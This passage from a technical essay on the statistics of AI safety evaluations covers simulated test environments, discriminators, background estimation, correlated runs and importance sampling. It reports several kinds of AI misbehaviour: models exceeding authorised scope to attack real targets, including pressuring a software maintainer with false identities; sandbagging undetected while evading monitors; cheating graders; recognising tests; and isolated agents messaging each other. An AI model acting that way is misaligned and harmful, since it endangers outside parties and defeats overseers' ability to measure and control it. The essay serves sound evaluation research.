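A forecast can be wrong because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated surroundings differ from the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on its own conversations, for which they knew the real rates. The error in the forecast is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

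Both rates in the first ratio come from the simulation, so only the conversations differ. The second ratio uses the same model and the same source of conversations for both rates, so any difference beyond chance comes from the surroundings. This is close to a closure test, because a faithful simulation should reproduce the known rate.

The simulated surroundings caused most of the largest errors. The real rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast. With perfect surroundings, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the surroundings must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this, but they have not shown how well the corrected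 version forecasts the rates of a later ChatGPT model.

The two errors can also offset each other, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that either part is right. If old conversations make a behaviour look twice as common and the surroundings make it look half as common, the forecast will be correct by luck. The next model may change only one of these errors.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also usually have no real rate to compare the simulation with. For example, nobody has a record of how often a given model breaks into real companies when criminals ask it to. Evaluators can check the simulation on more common and less harmful behaviour, such as giving up early or misreading a tool's output, but they then have to argue that a simulation that is accurate for those behaviours is also accurate for the rare one. That may not be true, since the simulation that missed calculator hacking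 forecast several other behaviours well.

### Asking a discriminator to find the simulated run

Simulating a chat reply is easier than simulating the work of an agent, which may call hundreds of tools in a single task. The results of those calls depend on files and online services that may have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent.

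The simulator's responses became more realistic when Williams and colleagues gave it the original run to copy from, the code as it stood at the time, a searchable collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. It could run many commands on the actual code instead of predicting their output.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 tested the simulation's realism by trying to pick the real continuation of a task from a pair in which the other was simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulation ran without the extra aids, and in 49.5% when it ran with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in employees' real use, which is stronger evidence because it compares the quantity of interest directly.

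Even the best possible discriminator would reveal little about rare events. A result of 49.5% means that the discriminator was right 50.5% of the time. If no discriminator could do better, no kind of run could differ in frequency between the two sets by more than 1 percentage point, or 1,000 in 100,000. Calculator hacking occurred 35 times in 100,000 replies, so a simulation could leave out a behaviour this rare and still look nearly perfect. Another discriminator might also do better than this one, especially since Williams and colleagues had improved the simulator over eight rounds by testing it against versions of the same discriminator.

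An average near 50% can also result from faults that offset each other. The discriminator might pick the simulated run as real on simple tasks, because it is tidier, and reject it on tasks with network failures. Evaluators should check the most important runs separately. In a hacking test, those are the runs in which the model gets close to the target, because an implausible simulated response there could stop an attack that would work on a real system, or let one succeed that would fail.

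### Varying the assumptions

Even if simulated runs look realistic, the result may depend on one doubtful assumption. Particle physicists therefore repeat an analysis with different assumptions and treat the spread of results as an uncertainty. *Tune In and Find Out*, by the philosopher Boge, gives the example of how quarks combine into larger particles. One model treats the force between quarks as a string that can break, while another mostly ignores the force and groups the quarks into clusters. Neither model is exactly right, but a result that barely changes between them probably doesn't depend on the errors in either.

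Boge argues that agreement between different uses of simulation justifies even more trust. Physicists can simulate complete sets of events for several values of an unknown quantity and see which set best matches the data. They can also calculate as much as possible directly from theory and use simulation only for the detector's response. A flaw in one method may not affect the other, so agreement rules out some ways the result could be an artefact.

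Boge worries about free parameters, the adjustable numbers in a simulation that theory doesn't fix. The large collaborations at the Large Hadron Collider run the same simulation program with different sets of values, called "tunes", for different purposes. If the numbers described something real, one set should work for every purpose. Some physicists have proposed tuning the simulation on the data under analysis, which risks circular reasoning unless they tune it on features that hardly depend on the quantity they want to measure. Boge concludes that such simulations can be reliable instruments without being true descriptions, much as an adjustable gauge can give correct readings after calibration.

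The invented example has the same problem. Suppose the evaluators adjust their simulation until it reproduces the 12 successes in 3,000 control runs, or 4 per 1,000. They could attribute 2.5 of those 4 to leaked answers and 1.5 to grading errors, or 0.5 to leaked answers and 3.5 to grading errors. Both tunes fit the control count equally well. But if leaked answers work twice as often in the target networks, the first tune predicts 6.5 background successes per 1,000 target runs and the second predicts 4.5. Checking a sample of the scorer's verdicts by hand would show which tune is closer to the truth.

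Wendy Parker, another philosopher of science, describes simulation results as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. That other evidence is the observations and theory used to build the simulation. A result can still teach people something new if they lacked that evidence or could not have worked out what it implied. This view fits the simulated background well. If the simulation predicts 4 false successes from a measured grading-error rate, the prediction is as good as that measurement, and citing both as independent support would count the same evidence twice.

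Parker's and Boge's views are compatible, and together they suggest that a variation is worth more if it draws on different evidence. Williams and colleagues, for example, replaced OpenAI's recent private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecasting error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the simulation still correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would have the higher rate of a given misbehaviour. Outsiders can therefore learn something without private data, although the choice of conversations affects the accuracy of the forecasts.

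Simulated networks contain assumptions too, some of them accidental. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's Zero Energy network in every run they completed. A wrongly configured router let the model pass off its connections as internal and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well inside the simulation. To find out how much these faults matter, evaluators can fix the router and repeat the runs, then try the security feature on physical machines. Until someone does this, the results are strong evidence that the models can take over the network AISI built, but weaker evidence that they could take over the one it intended to build.

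### When the simulator is a relative of the tested model

In OpenAI's study, the tested models, the graders, the tool simulator and the discriminator all belonged to the GPT-5 series. Related models probably share writing habits and gaps in knowledge, so checks that look independent may not be.

A simulator may get a command wrong and generate successful output where a real computer would return an error. If the tested model makes the same mistake about the command, it will carry on, and a related discriminator will classify the output as real. The simulation then overstates what the model can do. It could also understate it, if the simulator wrongly generates an error message for an unusual attack that would work on a real computer.

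A grader related to the tested model may fail to flag a rule violation that the model has justified, because the grader would have produced the same justification. Comparing the forecast with reality does not expose this problem, since Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release. If a grader missed half of all cases both times, the forecast would look perfect even though both rates were half the true value. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates come from an imperfect measurement procedure.

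Evaluators can reduce these shared errors by using models from different developers as the simulator, discriminator and grader, and by replacing those models with ordinary software or people where possible. Running commands on a real machine removes the simulator's false memory. Changing developers helps less, because models from different companies still learn from much of the same text.

### A model that may recognise the test

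Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure how easy this is, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts as tests, but it gave that label to only 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious features such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py" made the tests recognisable. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

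A model that can recognise tests when asked may not have done so during the run, so Williams and colleagues also looked for signs in the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while working. In tests of its alignment, it wrote about being tested in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee its work in 62 to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Their simulated conversations, which replayed real ones, came within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates on all three measures, so replaying removes most of the clues that the model is being tested.

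Hiding the clues is harder in a long hacking test, because the model can explore its surroundings. AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias a capability estimate in either direction. A model that holds back during tests will look less capable than it is. One that focuses on how the scorer works may find more ways to cheat, which raises the background and makes the model look more capable unless the evaluators catch the cheating. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, the test may still correctly measure what the model can do, but it overstates how readily the model would attack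 a real company.

How much the estimate falls when a model holds back depends on two numbers. Let *a* be the share of otherwise successful runs in which the model recognises the test, and *h* the share of those in which it then deliberately fails. The signal without this effect would be

recorded signal / (1 − *a* × *h*)

In the invented example, with an estimated signal of 8 and *a* at 0.99, the corrected signal is 8.9 if the model holds back in a tenth of the cases it recognises, and 73 if it holds back in nine tenths. Measuring *a* is therefore of little use unless the evaluators also know *h*. They can't work out *h* from the count, because a deliberate failure may look like an honest one. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't a reliable way to find *h* either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection in tests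 that pushed it to evade its monitors.

The model's ability to recognize tests can also distort the background estimate. If the repaired networks look more artificial than the target networks, the model may cheat at different rates in the two, and the evaluators have to allow for this in the transfer factor. They can check whether the repaired networks look more artificial by using a detector to label transcripts from both sets. If it labels far more of the control runs than the target runs as tests, the two sets are probably not comparable.

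### Real actions on a live network

AISI has seen models take unauthorised actions both on the real internet and in a complete simulation. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks, but gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI explains that the instructions listed the networks the models could attack and that AISI had not authorised any other attacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models went beyond those limits in 10 runs and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

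The 19 actions were not independent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most in one connected series, and some runs found and reused accounts that an earlier run had left online. Counting runs therefore gives a better rate than counting actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. Even the 9 runs may not be independent, since what one run left online could have made such actions more likely in later runs.

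Faults in the test also contributed. In several runs, incorrect instructions led the model to conclude it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. AISI believes such nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some runs went wrong even with correct instructions.

AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the models recognised that their actions were real. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. So evaluators can't assume that a model will behave carefully once its surroundings are real, because a model that has seen many simulations may mistake reality for another one.

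### Reproducing the behaviour in simulation

AISI then tried to reproduce this behaviour safely. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, put OpenAI's models into hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident and all earlier attempts had failed. Another model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the responses of every computer, website and person. The team had a model write 100 scenarios, ran each one five times, and turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

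Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Souly and colleagues count an attack as completed if the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project, whether the simulated maintainer accepted the code or blocked it. Some runs used up their budget before reaching that point, so longer runs might have produced a higher figure. The percentages measure how often a model attempts an attack in scenarios written to provoke one. They don't show how often it would attack during ordinary work, or whether a real attack would succeed, since another model decided how every defence responded.

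Souly and colleagues took the 10 scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often in early testing and added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with an attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. On the same 10 scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a particular action in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, whereas a human operator might have refused. In 44% of runs, Astra treated the reply as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the automatic reply may have raised Astra's attack rate without affecting theirs.

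Astra also recognised some flaws in the simulation and sometimes gave them as its reason for attacking. It did this more often than the older models, which may explain part of the difference between 29% and 6%. But its judgement was unreliable. In one run it took a code for a fake because it counted 63 characters when there were 64. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues suggest that the talk of simulation may sometimes have been an excuse rather than the cause, and they say they can't tell how much of the increase it explains.

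The researchers had already tried to make the simulation more convincing. Tested models recognised the simulation more often in an earlier version, which supplied the results in OpenAI's system card. In the later version, Opus 5 used simple tools to calculate details such as file fingerprints correctly. When the tested model pointed out a mistake, Opus 5 could rewind the run and replace the faulty response. Rewinding makes the simulation more realistic, but it also removes from the transcript some of the evidence that the model recognised the simulation. If the model notices a mistake but doesn't mention it, the mistake isn't corrected.

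OpenAI's own simulation ranked the two newest models in the opposite order from AISI's. OpenAI ran both on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rankings could be correct, because most programming tasks have an honest solution, while AISI's scenarios began after every honest attempt had failed. Astra might break rules less often in general but more often when it has run out of permitted options, so neither rate is a reliable forecast for the other kind of task.

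Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough comparison between AISI's simulation and reality. The model attempted an attack in 6.3% of simulated runs and took unauthorised actions in 1 of 35 runs (about 3%) on the live internet. The two figures count somewhat different actions under different instructions. With only 35 real runs, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 15%, so even a simulation that was wrong by a factor of two in either direction would have been consistent with the real result.

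## Testing for an excess when the background is uncertain

The evaluators in the invented example recorded 12 successes in 1,000 target runs and 12 in 3,000 control runs, which gave an expected background of 4 successes in the target runs. To test for an excess, they calculate the probability that background alone would produce 12 or more successes. This probability can be less than 1 in 1,000 or more than 1 in 5, depending on what they assume about the background.

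### Three tests of the same counts

If the evaluators knew that the background averaged exactly 4, they could use the Poisson distribution directly. The probability of 12 or more successes with a mean of 4 is 0.0009, which corresponds to a Z-value of about 3.1.

But they estimated the expected background of 4 from only 12 control successes, and a count of 12 could easily come from a true average of 9 or 16. They can allow for this noise by considering all 24 successes together. There are three times as many control runs as target runs, so if there is only background, each success has a 1 in 4 chance of coming from a target run. The probability that at least 12 of the 24 come from target runs is then 0.0072, which corresponds to a Z-value of about 2.4. Allowing for noise in the control count makes the p-value about eight times as large.

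Both tests assume that false successes are equally common in the two sets. If they are twice as common per target run, perhaps because of a stray file found only in the target networks, each success has a 0.4 probability of being in the target runs. The p-value is then 0.21, so there is hardly any evidence of an excess.

| Background per target run, compared with a control run | Chance that a false success is in the target runs | p-value | Z-value |
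|---|---|---|---|
| Half as frequent | 0.14 | 0.00004 | 4.0 |
| Equally frequent | 0.25 | 0.0072 | 2.4 |
| 1.4 times as frequent | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| Twice as frequent | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.8 |

Vianello (2017), in *Significance of an excess in a counting experiment*, suggests this kind of check for telescopes. If astronomers know that the background near a source can differ by up to 20% from the background at the source, they can raise the estimate by 20% and repeat the test. They can also vary the percentage to see how robust a detection is. In the invented example, a background 40% more frequent in the target runs is enough to raise the p-value to 0.05. If evaluators report the 40% figure, readers can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

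### Deriving the binomial test

The second test needs no estimate of the background at all. Let *x* be the count in the target runs and *y* the count in the control runs. With background alone, their means are *b* and *τb*, where *τ* is again the ratio of expected control background to expected target background. The probability of seeing both counts is the product of two Poisson probabilities:

P(*x*, *y*) = [e^(−*b*) *b*^*x* / *x*!] × [e^(−*τb*) (*τb*)^*y* / *y*!]

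The total *N* = *x* + *y* also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean (1 + *τ*)*b*. Dividing the expression above by the probability of that total gives the probability of *x* once the total is fixed:

P(*x* | *N*) = [*N*! / (*x*! *y*!)] × [1/(1 + *τ*)]^*x* × [*τ*/(1 + *τ*)]^*y*

The unknown *b* has cancelled, leaving the binomial distribution for the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. With *τ* = 3, the chance of heads is 1/4, and the probability of at least 12 heads in 24 tosses is 0.0072. This p-value still depends on *τ*, so any error in *τ* changes it.

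Statisticians worked out this test in 1940. Cousins and colleagues found that physicists and astronomers had almost entirely overlooked it as a solution to the on/off problem.

### Averaging over the background

Another approach is to average the p-value over all possible backgrounds, weighting each by how plausible it is. The p-value for 12 successes is 0.0009 if the background is 4, 0.02 if it is 6 and 0.11 if it is 8. It rises so steeply that the average depends mostly on how much weight the evaluators give to backgrounds well above their best estimate.

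If the evaluators use a bell curve centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 1.15, the average p-value is about 0.004 and the Z-value about 2.7. A bell curve is symmetric, but the uncertainty left by a small count is not, because high backgrounds remain more plausible than equally distant low ones. If the evaluators start with all background values equally plausible and update on the Poisson count of 12, they get a lopsided curve with a longer upper tail, and the average p-value rises to 0.0072. Cousins and colleagues prove that this version always gives exactly the same p-value as the binomial test, although the two methods start from different ideas of probability.

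### Refitting the background under each hypothesis

The profile likelihood method compares two fits to the same data. In the background-only fit, the evaluators choose the background that makes the two counts most probable. That gives an expected count of 24/(1 + 3) = 6 in the target runs and 18 in the control runs, a poor match to the 12 observed in each. In the other fit, they can also add a signal, and a background of 4 with a signal of 8 matches both counts exactly.

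The data are about 32 times as probable under the second fit. That likelihood ratio is the most favourable one possible for the signal, since the evaluators chose its size after seeing the counts. To allow for this, they convert the ratio into a Z-value with a formula that holds for large counts:

Z = √(2 ln(likelihood ratio)) = √(2 [*x* ln(*x*(1 + *τ*)/*N*) + *y* ln(*y*(1 + *τ*)/(*τN*))])

In the invented example, this gives a Z-value of 2.6, compared with 2.4 from the binomial test. Most of the difference comes from how the two methods treat the observed count. Canonero and Cowan (2026) explain in *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty* that when the background is known, such formulas approximate a p-value that includes only half the probability of the observed count. Including only half the probability of exactly 12 in the binomial test also raises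 its Z-value to 2.6.

The main advantage of refitting is that it can account for uncertainty in *τ*. Vianello and Williams both let the fit adjust *τ*, with a penalty that grows as *τ* moves away from its best estimate. With a 30% uncertainty, the best background-only fit in the invented example raises the target background by about a third relative to the control background, giving 7.3 expected false successes in the target runs. The Z-value falls from 2.6 to 2.3. With a 50% uncertainty, the Z-value is 1.9.

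Refitting can also use more information than the counts. *Profile likelihood ratio analysis techniques for rare event signals* (Billard, 2013) describes a dark-matter search, CDMS II, whose silicon detectors recorded three candidate events. The main source of background should have produced about 0.41 events. A background averaging exactly 0.41 would produce three or more events about 0.8% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty in that figure and for two smaller sources raised the probability to 5.4%. When the team also fitted the energies of the three events, the p-value fell to 0.19%.

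AI evaluators could similarly use the number of steps a model completed or the time it took, but they would need enough false successes to know how these features vary in the background. The CDMS II team left two available measurements out of its fit because it had too little data on their distributions. Billard warns that the result depends on the accuracy of the background estimates, which in rare-event searches come from very few events.

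### How often the tests give false alarms

A test with a p-value threshold of 1 in 740 should give a false alarm in at most 1 in 740 experiments without a signal. Cousins and colleagues checked whether the binomial test, the profile likelihood and averaging over a bell curve stay within such limits. They calculated how often each method would report a Z-value of at least 1.28, 3 or 5 when there was only background, for a wide range of true backgrounds and values of *τ*.

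The binomial test never gave more false alarms than its stated rate allows. With very small counts it gave far fewer, because counts are whole numbers and the p-value can only change in jumps. As a result, the test will also miss more real signals at those counts.

Averaging over a bell curve did worst when the control data were scarce. In one case, where the background averaged 100 in both the target and control measurements, results reported as Z = 5 occurred as often as true Z = 4.2 results should, nearly 50 times too often. The profile likelihood was almost exactly right in that case. Elsewhere it overstated Z by at most half a unit, and usually by much less. Cousins and colleagues recommend the binomial test for general use on such problems and suggest routinely calculating the profile likelihood too.

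Physicists often divide the estimated signal by the square root of the background. This ignores the error in the background estimate, so it can badly overstate the significance. In the invented example, it gives a Z-value of 8/√4 = 4. Cousins and colleagues include an artificial case with 200 events in the target measurement and 10 in a control measurement a tenth as large, so the expected background is 100. Dividing by the square root of the background gives a Z-value of 10, while the binomial test gives 2.2.

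They also warn that when the background error is described with a bell curve, the Z-value is unreliable if Z times the error is larger than the background. A bell curve is symmetric, so its lower part then includes negative backgrounds, which are impossible. That leaves little reason to trust the corresponding upper part, on which the Z-value depends. For a relative background error *d*, the warning applies when Z is greater than 1/*d*, so an error of 50% makes any Z-value above 2 suspect.

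The binomial test's limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if *τ* is right. If the background is more common in the target runs than the evaluators think, false alarms can exceed that limit. *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments* (2020) also assumes that *τ* is known and leaves the case of an uncertain *τ* to other work.

### The limit set by systematic uncertainty

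If *τ* were exact, evaluators could always strengthen the evidence for a real signal by adding runs. Ten times as many runs of both kinds, with the same success rates, would raise the profile-likelihood Z-value from 2.6 to 8.3. A systematic uncertainty in the background limits how much additional runs can strengthen the evidence.

Suppose that background alone produces *b* recorded successes on average. The count then varies by about √*b* from one experiment to the next, and the estimate of *b* may also be wrong by about *db*. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a signal *s* has a Z-value of about

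Z = *s* / √(*b* + *d*²*b*²)

With *k* times as many runs, *s* and *b* both become *k* times as large:

Z = *ks* / √(*kb* + *d*²*k*²*b*²) = *s* / √(*b*/*k* + *d*²*b*²)

The first term under the root shrinks as runs are added, but the second does not change, so Z stays below *s*/(*db*) however many runs there are. With a signal of 8, a background of 4 and a relative error of 50%, Z is 2.8. Ten times as many runs raise it to 3.8, and the limit is 4.

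Because of this limit, a signal smaller than Z × *d* × *b* cannot reach the desired Z-value, however many runs evaluators add. For a Z-value of 3 in this example, the minimum signal is 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 6 successes per 1,000 runs.

These figures are probably too optimistic. Canonero and Cowan show that the simple formula is valid only if the signal and the square of the background error are both much smaller than the background. In this example, the signal is twice the background, and the squared error equals the background. Their fuller formula gives Z-values of 2.0 for the original runs and 2.6 for ten times as many, with a limit of 2.7 as the number of runs grows. By that formula, a signal must be at least about 9 per 1,000 runs to reach a Z-value of 3, more than the 8 in the example.

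The two limits differ because they assume different shapes for the uncertainty. To explain the whole excess, the background would have to be 12, which is 8 more than the estimate. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, that is four standard deviations. The fuller formula treats the uncertainty as if it came from a control count of only four events, which makes a large underestimate more plausible. The limit would be lower still if the standard deviation were half of the true background rather than half of the estimate. For a true background of 12, the standard deviation would then be 6, and an estimate of 4 would be only 1.3 standard deviations too low. The simple formula's values of 2.8 to 4 are all above 1/*d* = 2, so the warning sign applies to all of them.

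Evaluators who are near the limit should therefore reduce *d* or *b* instead of adding runs. Halving *d*, for example by measuring *τ* in more closely matched control runs, doubles the limit under either formula. Removing a source of background also raises the limit. Leaked answers caused 2.5 of the 4 false successes in the earlier simulation, so replacing the tasks whose answers had leaked would reduce the background to 1.5 and raise the fuller limit from 2.7 to 5.3, with *d* still at 50%.

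### Limited simulated samples

When *τ* comes from simulation, the number of simulated runs adds its own counting error. In an earlier example, a simulation predicted 15 false successes in the control runs and 5 in the target runs. If these figures came from simulating each set only once, the relative error on their ratio would be

√(1/15 + 1/5) = 0.52

or 52%. Together with the noise in the 12 real control successes, this gives an expected background of 4 ± 2.4. Simulating each set 100 times reduces the error on the ratio to about 5%, and the expected background becomes 4 ± 1.2. That is easy if the simulation is a short program that draws random numbers, but it can be expensive if every simulated run is a full attempt by a language model.

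Physicists have the same problem because simulating a single collision in detail can take minutes. Gavranovič and Kerševan (2023), in *Systematic evaluation of generative machine learning capability to simulate distributions of observables*, trained machine-learning models on ordinary simulated collisions and used them to generate many more with little computation. They tested whether these could replace the ordinary simulation in a search for a new particle. In their fit, each group of events had one parameter that could move the predicted background up or down within the counting error of the simulated sample, and a second for other systematic errors, which they set at 5%, 10% or 20%.

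As they generated more events, the error from the limited sample became negligible, and only the systematic error remained. The estimated signal also had a small bias, however much data they assumed the experiment would collect, because the generated events did not quite match the originals. The bias was well within the total uncertainty, but the signal in their test was only 5% of the background, so even slight errors in the generated background could matter. AI evaluators who have a language model write thousands of extra synthetic runs can expect a similar result.

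### Uncertainty about the uncertainty

The calculations so far take the systematic error *d* as given, but the evaluators have to choose its value. Particle physicists call the uncertainty in that choice an error on the error. *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations* (2024) notes that it can come from an unclear definition of one standard deviation, which is common when the error reflects a choice between two models. For example, if two kinds of control runs gave expected backgrounds of 4 and 9, the evaluators could take either the whole difference of 5 or half of it as one standard deviation, and the limit on Z would change by a factor of two.

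*Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (2018) proposes a fit in which the analyst supplies both an estimate of the systematic error and a relative uncertainty on that estimate. The fit can enlarge the error, subject to a penalty, if the data suggest that the estimate was too small. Canonero, Brazzale and Cowan (2023), in *Higher-order asymptotic corrections and their application to the Gamma Variance Model*, add that the usual formulas for p-values work well only if the relative uncertainty on the error is small. They provide corrections for cases where it is large.

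A Z-value can greatly overstate the evidence for an excess if its systematic error is only a rough estimate. Suppose the evaluators run five closure tests and use the typical miss as their systematic error. Even if the misses follow a bell curve centred on zero, five of them determine its width only to within about 30%. If counting noise is negligible, an excess of three estimated standard deviations has a p-value of about 0.015, compared with 0.00135 if the width were known exactly. For five estimated standard deviations, the p-value is about 0.002 instead of 3 in 10 million. These larger p-values come from Student's t-distribution, which has thicker tails than a bell curve because it allows for a width estimated from few values.

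### Runs that depend on one another

The Poisson and binomial tests also assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs on the same task usually are not. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows how to correct the standard error of an evaluation's average score when the questions come in related groups. He adds the covariance of every pair of scores in the same group to the ordinary variance. The corrected standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. Miller notes that repeated answers to one question need the same correction.

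Suppose that the 1,000 target runs in the invented example consist of 20 runs on each of 50 tasks, and that results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. For rare successes, this means that once one run on a task records a success, any other run on that task has about a 31% chance of recording one too. Each run has 19 others on its task, so the variance is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

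1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

The 1,000 runs are therefore equivalent to about 1,000/6.7 = 149 independent runs. If the control runs have the same structure, the Z-value from the profile likelihood falls from 2.6 to about 1.0.

More runs on the same tasks hardly help. Even 10,000 runs on these 50 tasks would be equivalent to only about 165 independent runs, and no number of runs on them could be equivalent to more than 50/0.3, or about 167. With 500 tasks and two runs on each, 1,000 runs would be equivalent to about 769 independent runs.

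The correction is only approximate when successes are rare, because a few tasks may produce all of them. Counting the tasks with at least one recorded success is safer. If the 12 target successes came from 4 of 50 tasks and the 12 control successes from 4 of 150, the evaluators could apply the binomial test to 4 target tasks out of 8 tasks with a success, again with a probability of 1/4. The p-value would be about 0.11 instead of 0.0072.

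Grouping runs by task doesn't help if runs on different tasks can influence one another. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in OpenAI's July cybersecurity evaluation had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated, so their runs were not independent. If one agent can pass a shortcut to all the others, hundreds of recorded successes may have a single cause. Evaluators would then have to treat the whole batch as one observation and repeat the test in several batches, with no communication between agents in different batches.

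## Estimating success rates too low to observe directly

If a model breaks into the invented network once in 100,000 attempts, 99% of tests with 1,000 target runs will record no genuine success. That rate could still matter, because attackers can make many attempts. To estimate it, evaluators can make far more runs, alter the runs to make successes common and then adjust the estimate for the change, or extrapolate from less extreme results. These methods are well established in statistics and physics. AI researchers have recently begun to test them, mostly on single answers.

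### The cost of plain sampling

If each of *n* independent runs succeeds with a small probability *p*, the expected count is *np* and its typical error is √(*np*). The relative error on the measured rate is therefore about

1 / √(*np*)

For an error of 10%, *np* must be 100. That takes 10 million runs if the rate is 1 in 100,000, and 100 billion if it is 1 in a billion.

Background successes make plain sampling even less practical. If 4 in every 1,000 runs produce a false success, those 10 million runs would yield about 40,000 false successes and only 100 real ones. Evaluators would have to read the log of every success, or know the background rate with a relative error well below 0.25%.

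### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, evaluators alter the conditions so that the event is common, then weight each hit to undo the change. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a particular run *x* under the original conditions and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the altered ones. The weight of that run is *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), and the estimated rate is

sum of the weights of the hits / number of altered runs

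Suppose 1% of altered runs succeed, and the alteration makes every successful run exactly 1,000 times as likely as it was originally. Each success then has a weight of 0.001. With 10,000 altered runs, evaluators would see about 100 successes and estimate the original success rate as 100 × 0.001 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The relative error is 10%, the same as for 10 million unaltered runs.

The weights usually vary, which makes the hits less informative. Their effective number is

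(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

and the relative error is about one over the square root of that. If 90 of the 100 hits have a weight of 0.0005 and the other 10 have a weight of 0.0055, the estimate is still 1 in 100,000. But the effective number of hits is only about 31, so the relative error rises to 18%.

A more serious problem arises if the altered conditions rule out one way of succeeding. Suppose the model gets in through a weak password in 6 of every million original runs and through a software flaw in 4, and the altered conditions make the password route common but the software route impossible. The estimate will then settle at 6 in a million instead of 10, however many runs the evaluators add. The effective number of hits won't reveal the error, because it depends only on the hits that occurred.

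Suppose instead that the software route occurs once in 10 million altered runs. The estimate is correct on average, but 999 out of 1,000 tests of 10,000 runs each will miss the route and give an estimate of about 6 in a million. In the remaining test, a single hit with a weight of 40 will raise the estimate to about 4 in 1,000, or 400 times the true rate.

False successes can also ruin the estimate. One false success with a weight of 1 would add 1 in 10,000 to the estimated rate, ten times the rate the evaluators want to measure. They therefore need to check the recorded successes by hand, which is feasible when there are only a hundred or so.

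### Tests on very small models

Much of the recent work on rare outputs builds on two studies, one of importance sampling and one of extrapolation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on language models with one, two and four layers. They used it to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next when the input was a random string from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words.

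To measure the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. At the lowest of these rates, 4.3 billion inputs produce the token only about four times, so the measured rate is uncertain by about 50%.

Each method could use 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the events even once. Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling, which both use gradients (measures of how the output responds to small changes in the input) to search for inputs that make the token more likely. Treating each input token separately worked better on the smaller models, while allowing for combinations of tokens worked better on the larger ones.

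They also tried a method that needs no examples of the event. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. It did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

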